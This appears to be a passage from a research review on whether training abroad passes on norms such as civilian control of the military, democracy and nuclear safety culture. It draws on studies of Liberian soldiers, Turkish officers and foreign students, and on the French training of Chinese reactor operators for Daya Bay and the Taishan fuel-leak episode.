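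*Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce, 2022) studies how soldiers in Liberia's present army respond to this kind of conflict. The United States rebuilt that army from scratch after a civil war that ended in 2003. The American contractors who ran the programme emphasised norms because they believed that most Liberians already knew how to fire a rifle "but did not know when or at whom". The first recruits had three weeks of teaching on the laws of war, human rights and relations with civilians. This course was cut first when money ran short, although some teaching on norms continued.

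Recruits joined in eight batches between 2006 and 2015. The first three batches had the full US training, the next two had part of it, and the last three had none. Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, an earlier version of the article, describes the experiment in detail:

1. In December 2017 a local firm surveyed 270 soldiers, whom it drew at random from unit rosters across the country. They made up about 15% of the army.
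2. A random half or so of them heard a story. Business owners go on strike after a large tariff increase, and people protest in the streets. The police are managing the protests, but the president wants to send a forceful message and calls on the army to stop them. The military commander refuses.
3. These soldiers then chose one of three opinions: the order was illegal and the army should not have intervened; the order was legal and it should have; or the question is unimportant, provided that soldiers obey their commander and stay united.
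4. The other soldiers heard no story and answered a question about peacekeeping. Its third option was that the army's role does not matter as long as it carries out the mission successfully.
5. Everyone then said, on a scale from 1 to 4, how far they agreed that the army should put the security of the people above the security of the government. They also answered questions about democracy and its alternatives, such as army rule.

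Liberian commanders helped write the story and considered the order clearly illegal. Joyce based the story on a real dispute between the army and the country's political leaders that had happened earlier that year but had never become public.

Among the 144 soldiers who did not hear the story, those with more US training expressed more support for liberal norms, including putting the people's security first. Joyce controlled for education, wealth and rank. This is some evidence that the training influenced beliefs in the way the trainers would have hoped.

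Hearing the story lowered agreement with putting the people first by nearly 0.25 points, equivalent to almost one soldier in four moving down one step on the scale. It also doubled the share who chose the third option, which Joyce reads as putting cohesion (the unity of the force) ahead of both other norms. Both changes were strongest among soldiers with US training. Support for democracy did not clearly change.

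Joyce's explanation is that soldiers usually follow a norm without weighing the consequences, but start to weigh them when two norms demand opposite things. Unity is then the safe choice. It also serves their interests, because a divided army may end up fighting itself. Training strengthens their attachment to unity by giving them a common identity and a stake in the institution.

The evidence that soldiers turned to unity is weaker than the evidence that they moved away from putting people first. As Joyce acknowledges, the two groups chose between differently worded options about different subjects, so the doubling may partly reflect the wording. The third option is also ambiguous because the commander in the story has refused to send soldiers against the protesters, so a soldier who wants everyone to follow the commander is, in this case, on the protesters' side.

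Two further tests give some support to Joyce's reading. Soldiers who had earlier described their units as poorly united were more likely to choose the third option after hearing the story, perhaps because they feared a split. Soldiers who heard the story were also somewhat more likely to mention unity or permanence when asked later what the army's motto, "A force for good", meant to them, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

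The comparison between trained and untrained soldiers needs the most caution. Only 49 of the 270 had no US training, and only 22 of those heard the story. If two of the 22 had answered "a lot" instead of "not at all", the group's average would have risen by 0.27 points (2 × 3 ÷ 22), more than the effect of the story in the full sample. Trained soldiers also began with higher support for putting people first, so their support had more room to drop.

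The trained soldiers had also served longer. Joyce points out that long service cannot simply have made soldiers hostile to liberal norms, since the longest-serving soldiers were the most supportive of those norms when they heard no story. But long service could still have made them more protective of the army in a crisis, whoever had trained them. Joyce accepts that military training in general may have this effect, and that American training is not necessarily worse than any other.

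In Liberia, American instructors taught that soldiers should obey only legal orders and that people come before governments. Senior Liberian officers said the United States had prepared them to be "very bold" in telling a president what the army could not do. Elsewhere the message is less consistent. A US defence official told Joyce that when foreign officers ask what to do about an illegal order, they get "54 different answers". American officers said privately that they tried to avoid the subject.

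Joyce recommends teaching openly which norm comes first when norms conflict, and building courts and legal rules that make clear to soldiers whether an order is lawful, rather than increasing the amount of training. In 2017 the Liberian army still had no working system of military justice. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Joyce's summary of the research for a military audience, published by the Modern War Institute, calls the neglect of this conflict between norms a blind spot in US training. An engineer could face a similar problem if her hosts taught her both to follow written procedures and to stop when something looks wrong, but not what to do when a procedure itself looks wrong.

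### Turkey: favours for American colleagues

Training can change how officers behave towards their hosts without leading them to adopt the hosts' standards. Kalin and Martinez Machain (2026), in *From Training to Influence*, studied whether Turkish officers who had trained in the United States were more willing to do informal favours for Americans and to ask them for favours. Turkey is a long-standing US ally, but many of its officers distrust the United States.

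Researchers interviewed 10 retired officers who had trained in the United States and surveyed 196 officers and non-commissioned officers. They analysed responses from 184, of whom 59 had US training. Each respondent read two scenarios. In the first, they command a unit on the Syrian border and an officer makes an informal request. In the second, they serve in a United Nations peacekeeping mission and need classified information that a colonel they already know could provide. About half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the other officer was American, and the rest read only that he was foreign. The table shows how many said they were somewhat or very likely to grant the request in the first scenario or make one in the second.

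| Respondents | Other officer is American | Other officer is "foreign" |
|---|---|---|
| US-trained: would grant a favour | 61% (19 of 31) | 21% (6 of 28) |
| Not US-trained: would grant a favour | 8% (4 of 53) | 7% (5 of 72) |
| US-trained: would ask for a favour | 81% (25 of 31) | 61% (17 of 28) |
| Not US-trained: would ask for a favour | 49% (26 of 53) | 63% (45 of 72) |

Describing the foreigner as American almost tripled the share of US-trained officers who said they would grant the request, but barely changed the share among other respondents. US-trained officers were also more willing to ask an American for help than an unspecified foreigner, while the others were less willing. Kalin and Martinez Machain take the willingness to ask as evidence that US-trained officers saw Americans as colleagues who owed them something in return, rather than as superiors they had to please.

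This is evidence of a network of personal ties and mutual trust, not of a shared norm. If the training had taught officers that they ought to help colleagues from other armies, it should have made them about as helpful to a foreign officer of unstated nationality. Instead, their answers depended heavily on who was asking. In Kelman's terms, this looks more like identification than internalisation.

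The interviews fit this reading. One pilot had driven six hours from Ankara to spend a weekend with an American friend stationed in Turkey. Another officer had happily helped a former classmate check facts about Turkish procedures before a NATO exercise, but added that not everyone from the programme would be close enough to feel comfortable asking.

There was also a smaller effect on willingness to help foreign officers in general. When the other officer was described only as "foreign", 21% of US-trained officers said they would grant a favour, compared with 7% of others. Kalin and Martinez Machain suggest that training abroad may make officers more open to international cooperation. But the estimate is very rough, because only six of the 28 US-trained officers in that condition said they would help.

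The experiment randomised the nationality in the scenario, not who received the training. It shows that the word "American" affected the two groups differently, but the officers who trained in the United States may have liked Americans more to begin with. However, interviewees said they had gone to advance their careers and that many of them had been sceptical of the United States beforehand. Some reported that colleagues called them too pro-American when they returned. The interviewees were recalling events from years earlier, and all of them came through personal contacts and referrals, which may have favoured people with fond memories.

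The effect was clear only among officers who had spent more than a year in the United States. That could be because trust grows with time, but only nine people with shorter training read each version of the scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence about short courses.

Such a network could still help a norm spread, since graduates who trust their former hosts can ask them for advice. That trust could equally lead graduates to do favors that serve only the hosts' interests.

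### From answers to conduct

Soldiers may tell a researcher what they think a good officer should say. Joyce tried to reduce this problem by asking about a fictional commander's decision instead of the soldier's own. Grewal's two surveys suggest that the problem is real. Almost all the senior officers surveyed through their association responded, and their answers clustered around the respectable ones. Answers to the online survey varied more, and a quarter of respondents skipped the question about a retired officer as president, while 37% skipped the one about voting. The two groups also differed in rank and age, so Grewal could not say how much of the contrast was due to the survey setting.

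When a researcher compares 28 people with 19, only a large gap can reach statistical significance, so the gaps that do reach it tend to be overestimates. Grewal found the same pattern in two separate groups, which is reassuring, but the direction of his results is more believable than their exact size.

The founding of the Tunisian party is one of the few pieces of evidence in these studies about what graduates later did. It was a peaceful and open way to enter politics, very different from the coups that cross-country researchers have focused on. Otherwise the studies mostly record opinions and hypothetical choices, which can be hard to interpret even when soldiers are frank. When Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if human rights and civilian control came into conflict, they immediately answered "Egypt". They meant 2011, when Egypt's army promised not to fire on the crowds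 demanding the president's removal, but the same army overthrew his elected successor two years later.

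## Students who return from universities abroad

Far more foreigners attend universities than military courses, and most choose for themselves where to go. The number of students abroad grew from about 50,000 in 1950 to more than 2 million in 2002. Some governments have paid for foreign students in the hope of spreading their political system. The United States funds the Fulbright Program, and in 1960 the Soviet Union founded the People's Friendship University in Moscow to prepare future socialist leaders in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers have therefore mostly asked whether students take home a belief in democracy. Such a belief is very different from a norm such as stopping a production line, so the results apply to engineers only by analogy.

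### Do their countries become more democratic?

Spilimbergo (2009), in *Democracy and Foreign Education*, concluded that countries become more democratic after their students train in democracies, and that training in undemocratic countries has no such effect. An earlier draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy* (2006), gives the method and estimates in detail.

For each country, Spilimbergo averaged the democracy scores of the places where its students were, weighting each place by its share of the students. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a country with 80% of its students in full democracies and 20% in full dictatorships would get 0.8. He took readings every five years between 1955 and 2000 and estimated this equation:

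D(t) = αD(t−5) + βE(t−5) + γS(t−5) + δH(t−5) + country effect + period effect + error

D is democracy at home, E is the population's average education, S is students abroad as a share of the population, and H is the average democracy of the host countries. The country effect removes anything about a country that stays the same, such as its language or colonial history, and the period effect removes worldwide trends. δ therefore measures how much more democratic than usual, if at all, a country became in the five years after its students had shifted towards democracies.

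Estimates of δ that allowed for country effects ranged from about 0.18 to 0.40 on Freedom House's index of political rights. If a tenth of a country's students abroad moved from full dictatorships to full democracies, H would rise by 0.1, and democracy at home should rise by 0.018 to 0.040 within five years. That is between a tenth and a quarter of a point on Freedom House's original seven-point scale. The link held on this index when Spilimbergo related changes in democracy to earlier changes in the students' numbers and destinations, but the changes in students explained only about 1% of the variation over five years.

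Where students went mattered much more consistently than how many were abroad. This is a problem for the idea that returning students spread democracy, because countries with more of them should then change more. H would be the same whether a country sent ten students or ten thousand to the same places, and Spilimbergo found that its effect did not generally depend on the number of students. In countries of fewer than 3 million people, however, having more students abroad was associated with more democracy on two of the three indices he used. A handful of graduates could plausibly make more difference in a small country.

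H can also rise when a host country becomes democratic, even if no student changes destination. If a wave of reform reaches the host a few years before it reaches the students' home country, the students will appear to have spread it. The published version controls for democracy in neighbouring countries, which should account for some of these cases.

Students may also choose democracies when they sense their own country is about to change. Chilean students began moving towards more democratic countries in the early 1980s, about five years before the dictatorship ended. Spilimbergo checked whether the level of democracy at home predicted where students later went, and on two of his three indices it did not. This makes it less likely that politics at home drives students' choices, but a country's past level of democracy may be a poor measure of what its students expect.

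In a more recent comparison of the former Soviet republics, Maia Chankseliani of the University of Oxford found that those with a high proportion of students in the European Union were more democratic and those with a high proportion in Russia were less so, according to Times Higher Education. But a government's relations with the EU and Russia could easily explain both where its students go and how democratically it governs.

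Even if where students study affects democracy at home, national data cannot show that any student changed their mind. Spilimbergo suggests several channels, and some don't require anyone to change their beliefs. A government that is short of qualified economists may have to accept some democracy before they will agree to serve as ministers. Foreign-educated critics may have better access to the foreign press, which makes repression more damaging to the government. Graduates who stay abroad can also influence politics at home.

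### Leaders who studied abroad

Studies of leaders can at least connect a person's education with what they later did. In *Say You're Leading a Country. Does Having a Western Education Matter?*, Krcmaric and Gift (2015) summarise their study of more than 500 leaders who had held power for at least three years in countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Those who had studied in the United States or Britain were about four times as likely to preside over a transition to democracy as other leaders who inherited a similar political situation. Such transitions are rare, so even the higher chance may be low.

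Countries that are ready for reform may also be more likely to choose a Western-educated leader. Krcmaric and Gift therefore looked at leaders who took over after a predecessor died in office of natural causes, and found the same pattern. But a natural death makes only the timing of the change close to random, so a ruling party that already wants reform can still pick a candidate with a foreign degree.

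In *Who Democratizes?*, Gift and Krcmaric (2017) propose two explanations. Western education may lead students to prefer democracy, or it may give them foreign connections that change what they stand to gain or lose by democratising. Only the first would mean that a norm had been transmitted.

Two notorious counterexamples studied technical subjects. Bashar al-Assad received part of his medical training in Britain, and Pol Pot studied engineering in France. Two cases prove little, but some broader evidence suggests that the subject studied matters. *Can You Teach Democracy?*, a JOP Blog post by Nieman and Allamong, describes a study of leaders from non-OECD countries between 1945 and 2015. Leaders with degrees in economics or law were the most likely to adopt liberal policies, including independent courts, human rights protections and open trade. Only those who attended university in the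 United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand were more likely to adopt such policies beyond democratic reform itself.

Nieman and Allamong think this is because universities in those countries offer more teaching in the social sciences and humanities, and because students there can argue with their teachers. But a government that already plans to open its economy may well look for an economist to lead it. Nieman and Allamong also found that leaders who had attended any university, even one at home, were more likely to carry out democratic reforms than leaders who had attended none. Researchers who compare foreign graduates with all other leaders could therefore mistake an effect of higher education for an effect of studying abroad.

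If Nieman and Allamong are right, an engineering student will probably absorb less of the host country's political outlook than a law student would. Engineering students may still absorb safety norms, because their courses can teach safety directly, just as law courses teach about courts and rights, and students may most readily adopt the norms of the field they came to study.

In *Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?*, Barceló (2018) studied more than 900 leaders from 147 non-Western countries between 1947 and 2001. He found that leaders who had attended university in a Western democracy were less likely to start military disputes with other states. The result held when he compared leaders of the same country and tried to account for how each came to power.

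Host governments often hope for more than peaceful neighbours, but the evidence on diplomatic support is less encouraging. Dreher and Yu (2016), in *The Alma Mater effect*, studied 831 leaders and their countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly between 1975 and 2011. On average, foreign-educated leaders were less friendly to their host country than leaders without foreign education were, but friendlier to other countries that broadly shared the host's culture and political goals. They were most distant from the host around elections.

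Dreher and Yu's explanation is that these leaders absorbed some of the host's outlook but had to prove their loyalty to voters at home. A leader educated in the United States can side with Canada without looking like an American client. If they are right, a sponsor who judged a programme by its graduates' loyalty to the host would conclude that it had failed, even though the host's values had spread. Returning engineers may face a milder version of this pressure. Colleagues might resist a rule that an engineer presents as the French way of doing things, but accept it if she justifies it by a near miss at their own plant.

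### Officials in Morocco and students from the United States

Leaders are a tiny and unusual group of graduates. Freyburg's *Transgovernmental Networks as an Apprenticeship in Democracy?* reports a survey of people with more ordinary jobs, 150 officials in Moroccan ministries. She surveyed them in the summer of 2008, when Morocco was a stable authoritarian monarchy. Sixty-three had spent at least six months in a democracy for study or work. Just over half had taken part in a Twinning project, a European Union scheme in which European civil servants join a ministry for up to two years and work with its staff on a particular problem, such as enforcing competition law.

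The officials rated eleven statements from 1 to 5. Eight described democratic ways of running an office, for example that civil servants should take account of citizens' concerns before making a decision. The other three described undemocratic ways, for example that officials should keep all government information within the government.

Officials in Twinning projects scored 1.69 points higher on the eight democratic statements, or about a fifth of a point per statement (p = 0.01; totals could range from 8 to 40). They were not significantly more likely to reject the undemocratic statements, and when Freyburg combined all eleven statements, the gap of 1.31 points could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). Time spent in a democracy made no significant difference on any of the three scales, and some estimates were slightly negative.

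Freyburg argues that people learn a norm better by practising it with peers than by living among people who follow it. Students abroad may see little of how a democratic government office works, and many spend their time with other foreigners. Twinning projects also allow a fairer comparison than study abroad. Each project covers a whole department, so officials rarely chose to join, and Freyburg compared them with officials in similar departments that had no project.

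Officials who had studied abroad were probably a more selected group. Freyburg notes that perhaps only people with close links to the elite, or a reputation for loyalty to the regime, could go. If so, studying abroad might have made them more democratic than they had been, but no more democratic than their colleagues. She doubts this, because such people should have looked clearly less democratic than their colleagues unless their time abroad had changed them a great deal. Nobody asked about their views before they left, so the question remains open.

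It is also unclear how far the Twinning officials believed what they said. Freyburg deliberately counts officials as partly socialised even if they have only learned which answers Europeans approve of. This definition is reasonable for her purpose, but it doesn't separate those officials from ones who have internalised the norms. She also didn't measure conduct. A European project leader told her that the Moroccans enjoyed being asked to think for themselves, but added, "They regret that they cannot work like this outside the program."

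Twinning is much closer to an engineer's training than a university degree is, because the participants were experienced professionals who worked on real problems with foreign colleagues in the same line of work. But the Europeans came to them, so they learned new methods in their own offices, alongside the people they would keep working with. An engineer who trains at a plant abroad gets the same kind of practice, but then has to explain the new methods to a crew that did not take part in the training.

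Jones, in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community*, dealt better with self-selection. During the winter break of 2008–2009, Jones surveyed 571 American students from 11 universities, of whom 286 had just returned from a semester abroad and 285 were about to leave for one. Both groups had chosen to study abroad, so that choice is unlikely to explain differences between them. The groups were similar in income, politics and previous travel. The returned group contained more final-year students, but Jones controlled for this.

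Most of the students went to Western Europe. If contact makes people feel that they share their hosts' values, it should have done so there, but the students who had returned felt that they had less in common with their hosts:

- They scored 1.7 points lower on a scale of shared values, or about 0.3 standard deviations.
- They were no warmer towards the host country's culture, but about five points warmer towards American culture on a 100-point scale.
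- They were more attached to the United States, but no more inclined to think it superior to other countries.
- They felt less threatened by the host country. When Jones asked them to imagine that it had developed the next generation of nuclear weapons, they rated the threat 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale.

Students can evidently come to trust a country without adopting its values. Jones suggests that they learned to see differences between countries as real but harmless. An engineer might likewise respect an unfamiliar safety rule as suited to her hosts but see no reason to follow it at home.

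The findings may not apply to engineers. The students spent only one semester abroad, mostly in friendly democracies whose values they had little reason to think better than their own, and they had no shared job to do with their hosts. But the method should suit training programmes well. If a programme takes people in two batches, an evaluator can survey the first batch when it returns and the second just before it leaves. This costs little but cannot show whether any change lasts.

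### Chinese students and discrimination

China sends more students abroad than almost any other country. Han and Zweig (2010), in *Images of the World*, compared the views of people who had returned to China from Japan and Canada with those of middle-class respondents to a 2006 national survey. The returnees were less nationalistic and more in favour of international cooperation. But nobody had surveyed them before they left, and people who choose to live in Canada may well have been less nationalistic to begin with.

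Fan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*, studied students who were still abroad. Pan and Xu, two of the researchers, describe the work on the political science website Good Authority. In spring 2020 the team surveyed more than 300 first-year Chinese students at 62 American universities and 500 first-year students at three leading universities in China. Those in the United States were less nationalistic, held more liberal views and supported the Chinese government less.

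Most of that gap probably does not come from American education, because these students were still in their first year. Pan and Xu also warn that students in China may have felt pressure to give politically safe answers.

The team then ran an experiment on the students in the United States, whom they divided at random into three groups. All three read a news article about Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom the authorities silenced after he spoke out about Covid-19 and who later died of the disease. What came with the article differed:

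1. The control group read a Chinese article and 10 comments from Chinese social media that criticised the government's response.
2. Another group read an American article and 10 critical comments from American social media.
3. The remaining group read an American article, five critical comments and five racist comments that blamed Chinese people for the virus.

Students who had read the racist comments were more likely than the control group to say that China's political system suits China and needs no change, but students who had read only criticism from Americans were not. The increase was largest among the least nationalistic students, who might otherwise have been the most open to democratic ideas. The racist comments did not lower the students' opinion of the American political system. Pan and Xu think anger at the comments caused the result.

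The third group also read only half as much criticism of the Chinese government as the others, which could account for some of the difference. Participants answered straight after reading, so their answers may reflect a passing mood. According to NextShark's *Racism Makes Chinese Students in the US More Supportive of China*, the result may not hold for older or graduate students, who are closer in age to most engineers on training courses. Still, the study was a randomised experiment, which is rare in this field, and it tested something that hosts can partly control.

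Something similar could happen in a workplace. In Kelman's terms, a crew that insults a foreign colleague gives her little reason to identify with it. She might still accept a safety rule because the evidence for it is good, but she might also feel more loyal to her own plant's practices.

### Who goes, who returns and how long attitudes last

Selection effects in who goes abroad weaken most of these studies, but a randomised trial of labour migration avoids this problem. In *How migrating overseas shapes political preferences*, Hanson reports a trial that helped people from India take jobs abroad. Migration made them more fiscally conservative, partly because they earned more and partly because they came to believe more in self-reliance and in their chances of getting ahead. The participants were workers, not students, but the trial shows that time abroad can change political attitudes,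 apparently even when no one sets out to teach those attitudes.

A second selection occurs when graduates decide whether to go home. Spilimbergo cites an estimate that 51% of the foreigners who completed graduate degrees in the United States in 1994 and 1995 were still paying taxes there in 1999. The share was 63% in computer science and engineering. Students from China and India were the most likely to stay, and without them the overall rate was much lower.

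Differences in who returns can distort a survey of returnees even if the evaluator knows everything about who went abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 engineers go abroad and half of them adopt the host country's norms. If 60% of those who adopt the norms stay there, but only 40% of the others do, 50 people return and 20 of them hold the norms. The survey would find a rate of 40%, although 50% of those trained adopted the norms. The 50% figure is more useful to a sponsor who wants to improve the course, and the 40% figure to one who wants to improve the plant at home, since it describes the engineers who return. The survey could instead overstate the share who adopted the norms if the most public-spirited graduates are the keenest to return.

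Returning has become much more common among Chinese people who study abroad. According to official figures reported by Chinascope, which translates Chinese news, 8.88 million people have studied abroad since 1978 and 6.44 million have returned. Of the returnees, 5.63 million have come back since late 2012, compared with about 0.8 million in the previous 34 years. *Study-abroad program bears fruit for nation* (Zou, 2026) reports that another 535,600 returned in 2025, while 570,600 went abroad. Han and Zweig surveyed returnees from the earlier period, when returning was less common, so their results may not describe today's returnees.

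Students who return now often have practical reasons. Caixin Global's *China's Overseas Graduates Return in Record Numbers as Job Market Shifts* (2026) cites a recruitment company's finding that the number of returnees looking for work in China reached an eight-year high in 2025, and that they prioritized salary and job security. An engineer who badly wants a secure job may be reluctant to confront her employer about safety, whatever she learned abroad.

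Foreign study can still help people reach influential posts. Researchers analysed about 15,000 CVs from elite Chinese universities and found that academics with graduate training abroad tended to work at higher-level institutions than those trained only in China (Times Higher Education, *Foreign education preference persists in Chinese recruitment*, 2024). The best-qualified people may have been the most likely to go abroad, so foreign training may explain only part of the difference.

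There is very little evidence on how long attitudes last. Jones surveyed students within weeks of their return, and Fan and colleagues within minutes of the reading. The studies of leaders cover much longer periods, but they record decisions, which depend on many things besides a leader's beliefs. Freyburg's officials were 41 years old on average, so many had probably studied abroad long before the survey. They may have come home more democratic and then gradually returned to their earlier views while working with their colleagues, or their views may never have changed.

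Recent work has not settled the matter. Jin, Wu and Le (2025), in *Crossing borders, shaping politics*, surveyed 1,014 Chinese returnees and found that their interest in politics was related to their education, age and individualistic values, but interest in politics does not show which political opinions they hold. *How international study is carried home* draws on interviews with 393 returnees from 68 countries about how they used their experience in institutions at home. Such interviews can reveal how a norm might pass from one country to another, but people are poor judges of what they would have believed had they never left. A review of 94 studies, *Western Promises?* (2026), describes the empirical debate as thin and recommends following individuals over time in their home countries.

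## Chinese reactor operators trained in France

Unlike most university students abroad, the Chinese engineers who trained in France around 1990 were preparing for one particular job. They were going to run Daya Bay, China's first large commercial nuclear plant, on the Guangdong coast about 55 km from Hong Kong. The French state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), led the plant's design and construction, and the trainees came home to reactors much like those in France. Their year abroad therefore had a good chance of transmitting safety norms, if such training can do so at all.

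### A year in a French control room

China sent three batches of young professionals, 115 in all, to France and Britain for about a year each, according to *Worth Their Weight in Gold* (Zhang, 2019), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. The first batch left in 1989 or soon after, under a training contract with EDF, according to the business news service Yicai Global. The year abroad was part of a programme lasting more than three years. Recruits studied reactor theory and French before they left. After they returned, they practised on a simulator at Daya Bay and sat an exam for a Chinese operator's licence.

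Chen Weizhong, a reactor engineering graduate, was 26 when he went to France in the second batch of trainees. He had never seen a real nuclear plant. Each trainee had an assigned post, and his was control room operator. By day he went to work with French instructors, watched what they did and asked questions. At night he studied theory, wrote reports on what he had learned and prepared questions for the next day. He sat an exam every two weeks. To understand the procedures he had to talk to about 20 French colleagues in a language that was new to him.

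This apprenticeship meets most of the conditions Checkel associates with successful socialisation. The trainees were young, contact was intense, the hosts had high status, and Chen learned more by questioning people than from lectures. He could also watch what French crews did when a procedure was slow or inconvenient. But the exams tested knowledge, and nobody seems to have asked the trainees before and after the training what they thought an operator should do. The three batches of trainees would have suited the method Jones used with American students.

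Apprentices also learn only the work that the host plant is doing while they are there. Back at Daya Bay, Chen's team had to check that a newly installed piece of equipment was ready to run. Chen did not know what to do, because the French plants where he had trained were already operating and he had never seen this stage. French experts had to help. Likewise, an AI company or a chemical plant that takes in trainees during a quiet year may teach them little about handling emergencies.

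Chinese media call the trainees "gold men" because of what their training cost. Zhang puts the average at 1.3 million francs, or $260,000, which would have bought about 21 kg of gold at the 1989–90 price of around $380 an ounce. Zhang equates the sum with 60 kg of gold, and Yicai Global with an adult's body weight in gold, but both overstate the amount. At Zhang's average, 115 places would have cost about $30 million, which is a large sum but less than 1% of the plant's $4 billion price.

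### What came home, and who came with it

The trainees were always meant to fill crucial posts at home, and many later rose higher. Yicai Global lists among them the chairman of China General Nuclear (CGN), the state company that grew out of the Daya Bay project, its general manager and the head of its British arm. By 2019 Chen Weizhong was general manager of the company that runs Yangjiang, another Guangdong plant. These posts gave them the authority to change how plants were run, although the programme's tough screening may have picked people who would have risen without the training.

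How the returnees used their authority is less clear. Zhang reports that they had learned precision in France and drilled their own apprentices in it. Chen told the magazine that nuclear safety was his top priority, but this is weak evidence, because almost any head of a nuclear plant would tell a reporter the same.

Training also moved to China. *Recent HRD Topics in the Nuclear Field of China* (Chen Gang, 2003) describes a centre at Daya Bay with more than 70 managers and teachers and two full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room. The French company Thomson-CSF had supplied a simulator in 1992, according to World Nuclear News' *Daya Bay simulator upgrade*. Chen Gang lists the length of courses and their attendance, which measure only exposure to the safety norm. By 2002, 822 people had taken the one-day course on nuclear safety culture, and 2,749 had taken a half-day refresher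 on "nuclear culture". In 2002 alone, 1,540 people took a two-day course on recognising and reducing human error. Trainee operators spent ten days on each of several simulator courses.

Daya Bay's managers also adopted rules that support the norm. HKNIC, a Hong Kong company with a stake in the plant, describes a routine called STAR (stop, think, action, review) and "no blame" reporting of mistakes, which a returning engineer could not have set up alone.

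Many foreign experts came to China as well. According to Yicai Global, more than 2,000 foreigners were at the site at the peak, and EDF says 100 of its own experts were there during the busiest period of construction. *From Chooz to the Ling'ao NPP* (Chen and Li, 2024), a history of the technology transfer, describes a gradual handover in which EDF's people did most of the testing and starting of the first reactor, while Chinese staff were mainly responsible for the second. EDF still has a maintenance adviser at the site.

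Some of the clearest signs of a changed norm come from this joint work in China. Pu Jilong, a former director of the plant, told Yicai Global that Chinese staff worked on site all day and ate there to speed up the work. The French angrily told them to stop, because food would attract rats, which could delay construction. Pu was impressed that the French worked slowly but did not set off in the wrong direction. Chen and Li likewise report that the project followed set procedures and did not normally rely on overtime, unlike China's earlier reactor programme. Putting procedure ahead of speed is close to the norm of putting safety ahead of output, and people who had never been to France could learn it at Daya Bay. This fits Freyburg's finding that Moroccan officials learned more from Europeans who came to work beside them than from time spent in Europe.

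### The operating record

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) compares plants on indicators such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Yicai Global reports WANO's results for six reactors, the two at Daya Bay and four at the neighbouring Ling Ao plant. Of their 72 indicators, 61 were in the best quarter worldwide and 53 in the best tenth.

That is an excellent record, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the training in France. The results date from more than 20 years after Daya Bay opened, and four of the six reactors came later. A plant also scores better on some WANO indicators by producing as much electricity as it can, so a crew that stopped whenever it was unsure might score worse. A fairer test would compare Daya Bay's early years with those of Qinshan, which China built mainly by itself, though the reactors there differ too.

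Good scores also depend on honest reporting. In March 2015 a pump failed at Yangjiang, and four operators covered it up. CGN said it learned of the failure only the following February, during a "self-inspection, self-correction campaign", according to Stephen Chen's *Technician shortage in China 'threatens nuclear plant safety'* in the South China Morning Post. The team leader lost his senior operator's licence and the other three received warnings. The operators had broken operating guidelines and then failed to record the event, according to Ng in *China's nuclear error and cover-up unlikely to hurt reactor exports, industry competitiveness*. The newspaper's two articles give different dates for when the ministry made the case public, May 2016 and 5 August, but both are more than a year after the failure.

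The operators hid the failure during a national campaign against concealment. *国家核安全局2014年报*, the 2014 annual report of China's National Nuclear Safety Administration, describes a drive to promote safety culture between August 2014 and August 2015, with "zero tolerance" for concealment and rule-breaking. The drive was meant to reach every licensed organisation and all key staff, so the four men very probably knew they should not hide the failure.

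The Yangjiang operators had also very probably trained in China, since the plant was new and the last batch of trainees had returned from France some 20 years earlier. The case is therefore evidence about whether the returnees passed the norm on to later operators. At least one crew did not follow it, but a single case cannot show how common concealment was, and the company did eventually find and report the failure.

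Later disclosures are more encouraging, but hard to interpret. The regulator published 16 safety failures at Chinese plants in 2016, all involving staff mistakes, according to Radio Free Asia's *China nuclear power plant incidents highlight 'systemic' safety concerns* (2017). A longer list could mean more mistakes or more honesty about them. On 28 January 2026, staff at Yangjiang began draining steam generators before cancelling the protection signals, and this triggered the start signal for a set of backup pumps. The Hong Kong government announced the error, which had no effect on safety, the next day in *Yangjiang power plant event reported* (2026). But an automatic signal during a planned overhaul is harder for a crew to hide than a failure that only they noticed.

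### Taishan, July 2021

Taishan, also in Guangdong, has two reactors of a French design called the EPR. CGN owns 51% of the operating company, EDF 30% and a Guangdong utility 19%. CGN and EDF had to deal with the same fault in 2020 and 2021.

A reactor's fuel sits in thin metal tubes called rods. If a tube cracks, radioactive gas leaks into the primary circuit, the closed loop of water that carries heat away from the core. This happened in Taishan's first reactor:

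- **October 2020:** The operator detected the problem. In December, EDF learned that the operator had begun discussing limits on the amount of gas in the water, according to Bloomberg's *China Nuclear Plant Issue Prompts Call for Meeting From EDF*.
- **14 June 2021:** EDF announced the gas build-up and said it had asked for a special board meeting. It thought it too early to say whether the reactor would have to stop.
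- **16 June:** The Chinese regulator estimated that about five of more than 60,000 rods had damage.
- **22 July:** The board met, and EDF published its view that in France it would shut the reactor down.
- **30 July:** CGN shut it down.

The leak was small by most standards. The core held 63,865 rods, and its designers had allowed for damage to 0.25% of them, or about 160. World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1* reports that the regulator called such damage "a common phenomenon", but it also gives an international average of about 14 leaks per million rods loaded, or roughly one in a core of this size. A French official told Bloomberg that the limits on gas exist to protect workers during maintenance, and that there was no risk of an explosion.

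In its 2021 statement on the board meeting, EDF agreed that the readings were below Taishan's legal limits and that those limits were consistent with international practice. But it described the situation as "evolving" and said its procedures for French reactors would have led it to shut down the reactor "in order to accurately assess the situation in progress ...". It added that the decision at Taishan belonged to the joint venture.

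This looks like a gap in norms. EDF would have shut the reactor down to find the cause, which nobody could establish while it was running. The Chinese-controlled operator knew of the problem for about nine months and kept the reactor running because the readings were within limits. The regulator also approved revised limits on gas in the primary circuit, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, but denied changing any limit on radiation outside the plant. If the revision raised the limits, the operator had kept within the rules partly by having them relaxed. Guangdong was also so short of electricity that more than 20 cities were rationing it, which gave the operator a reason to keep the reactor running.

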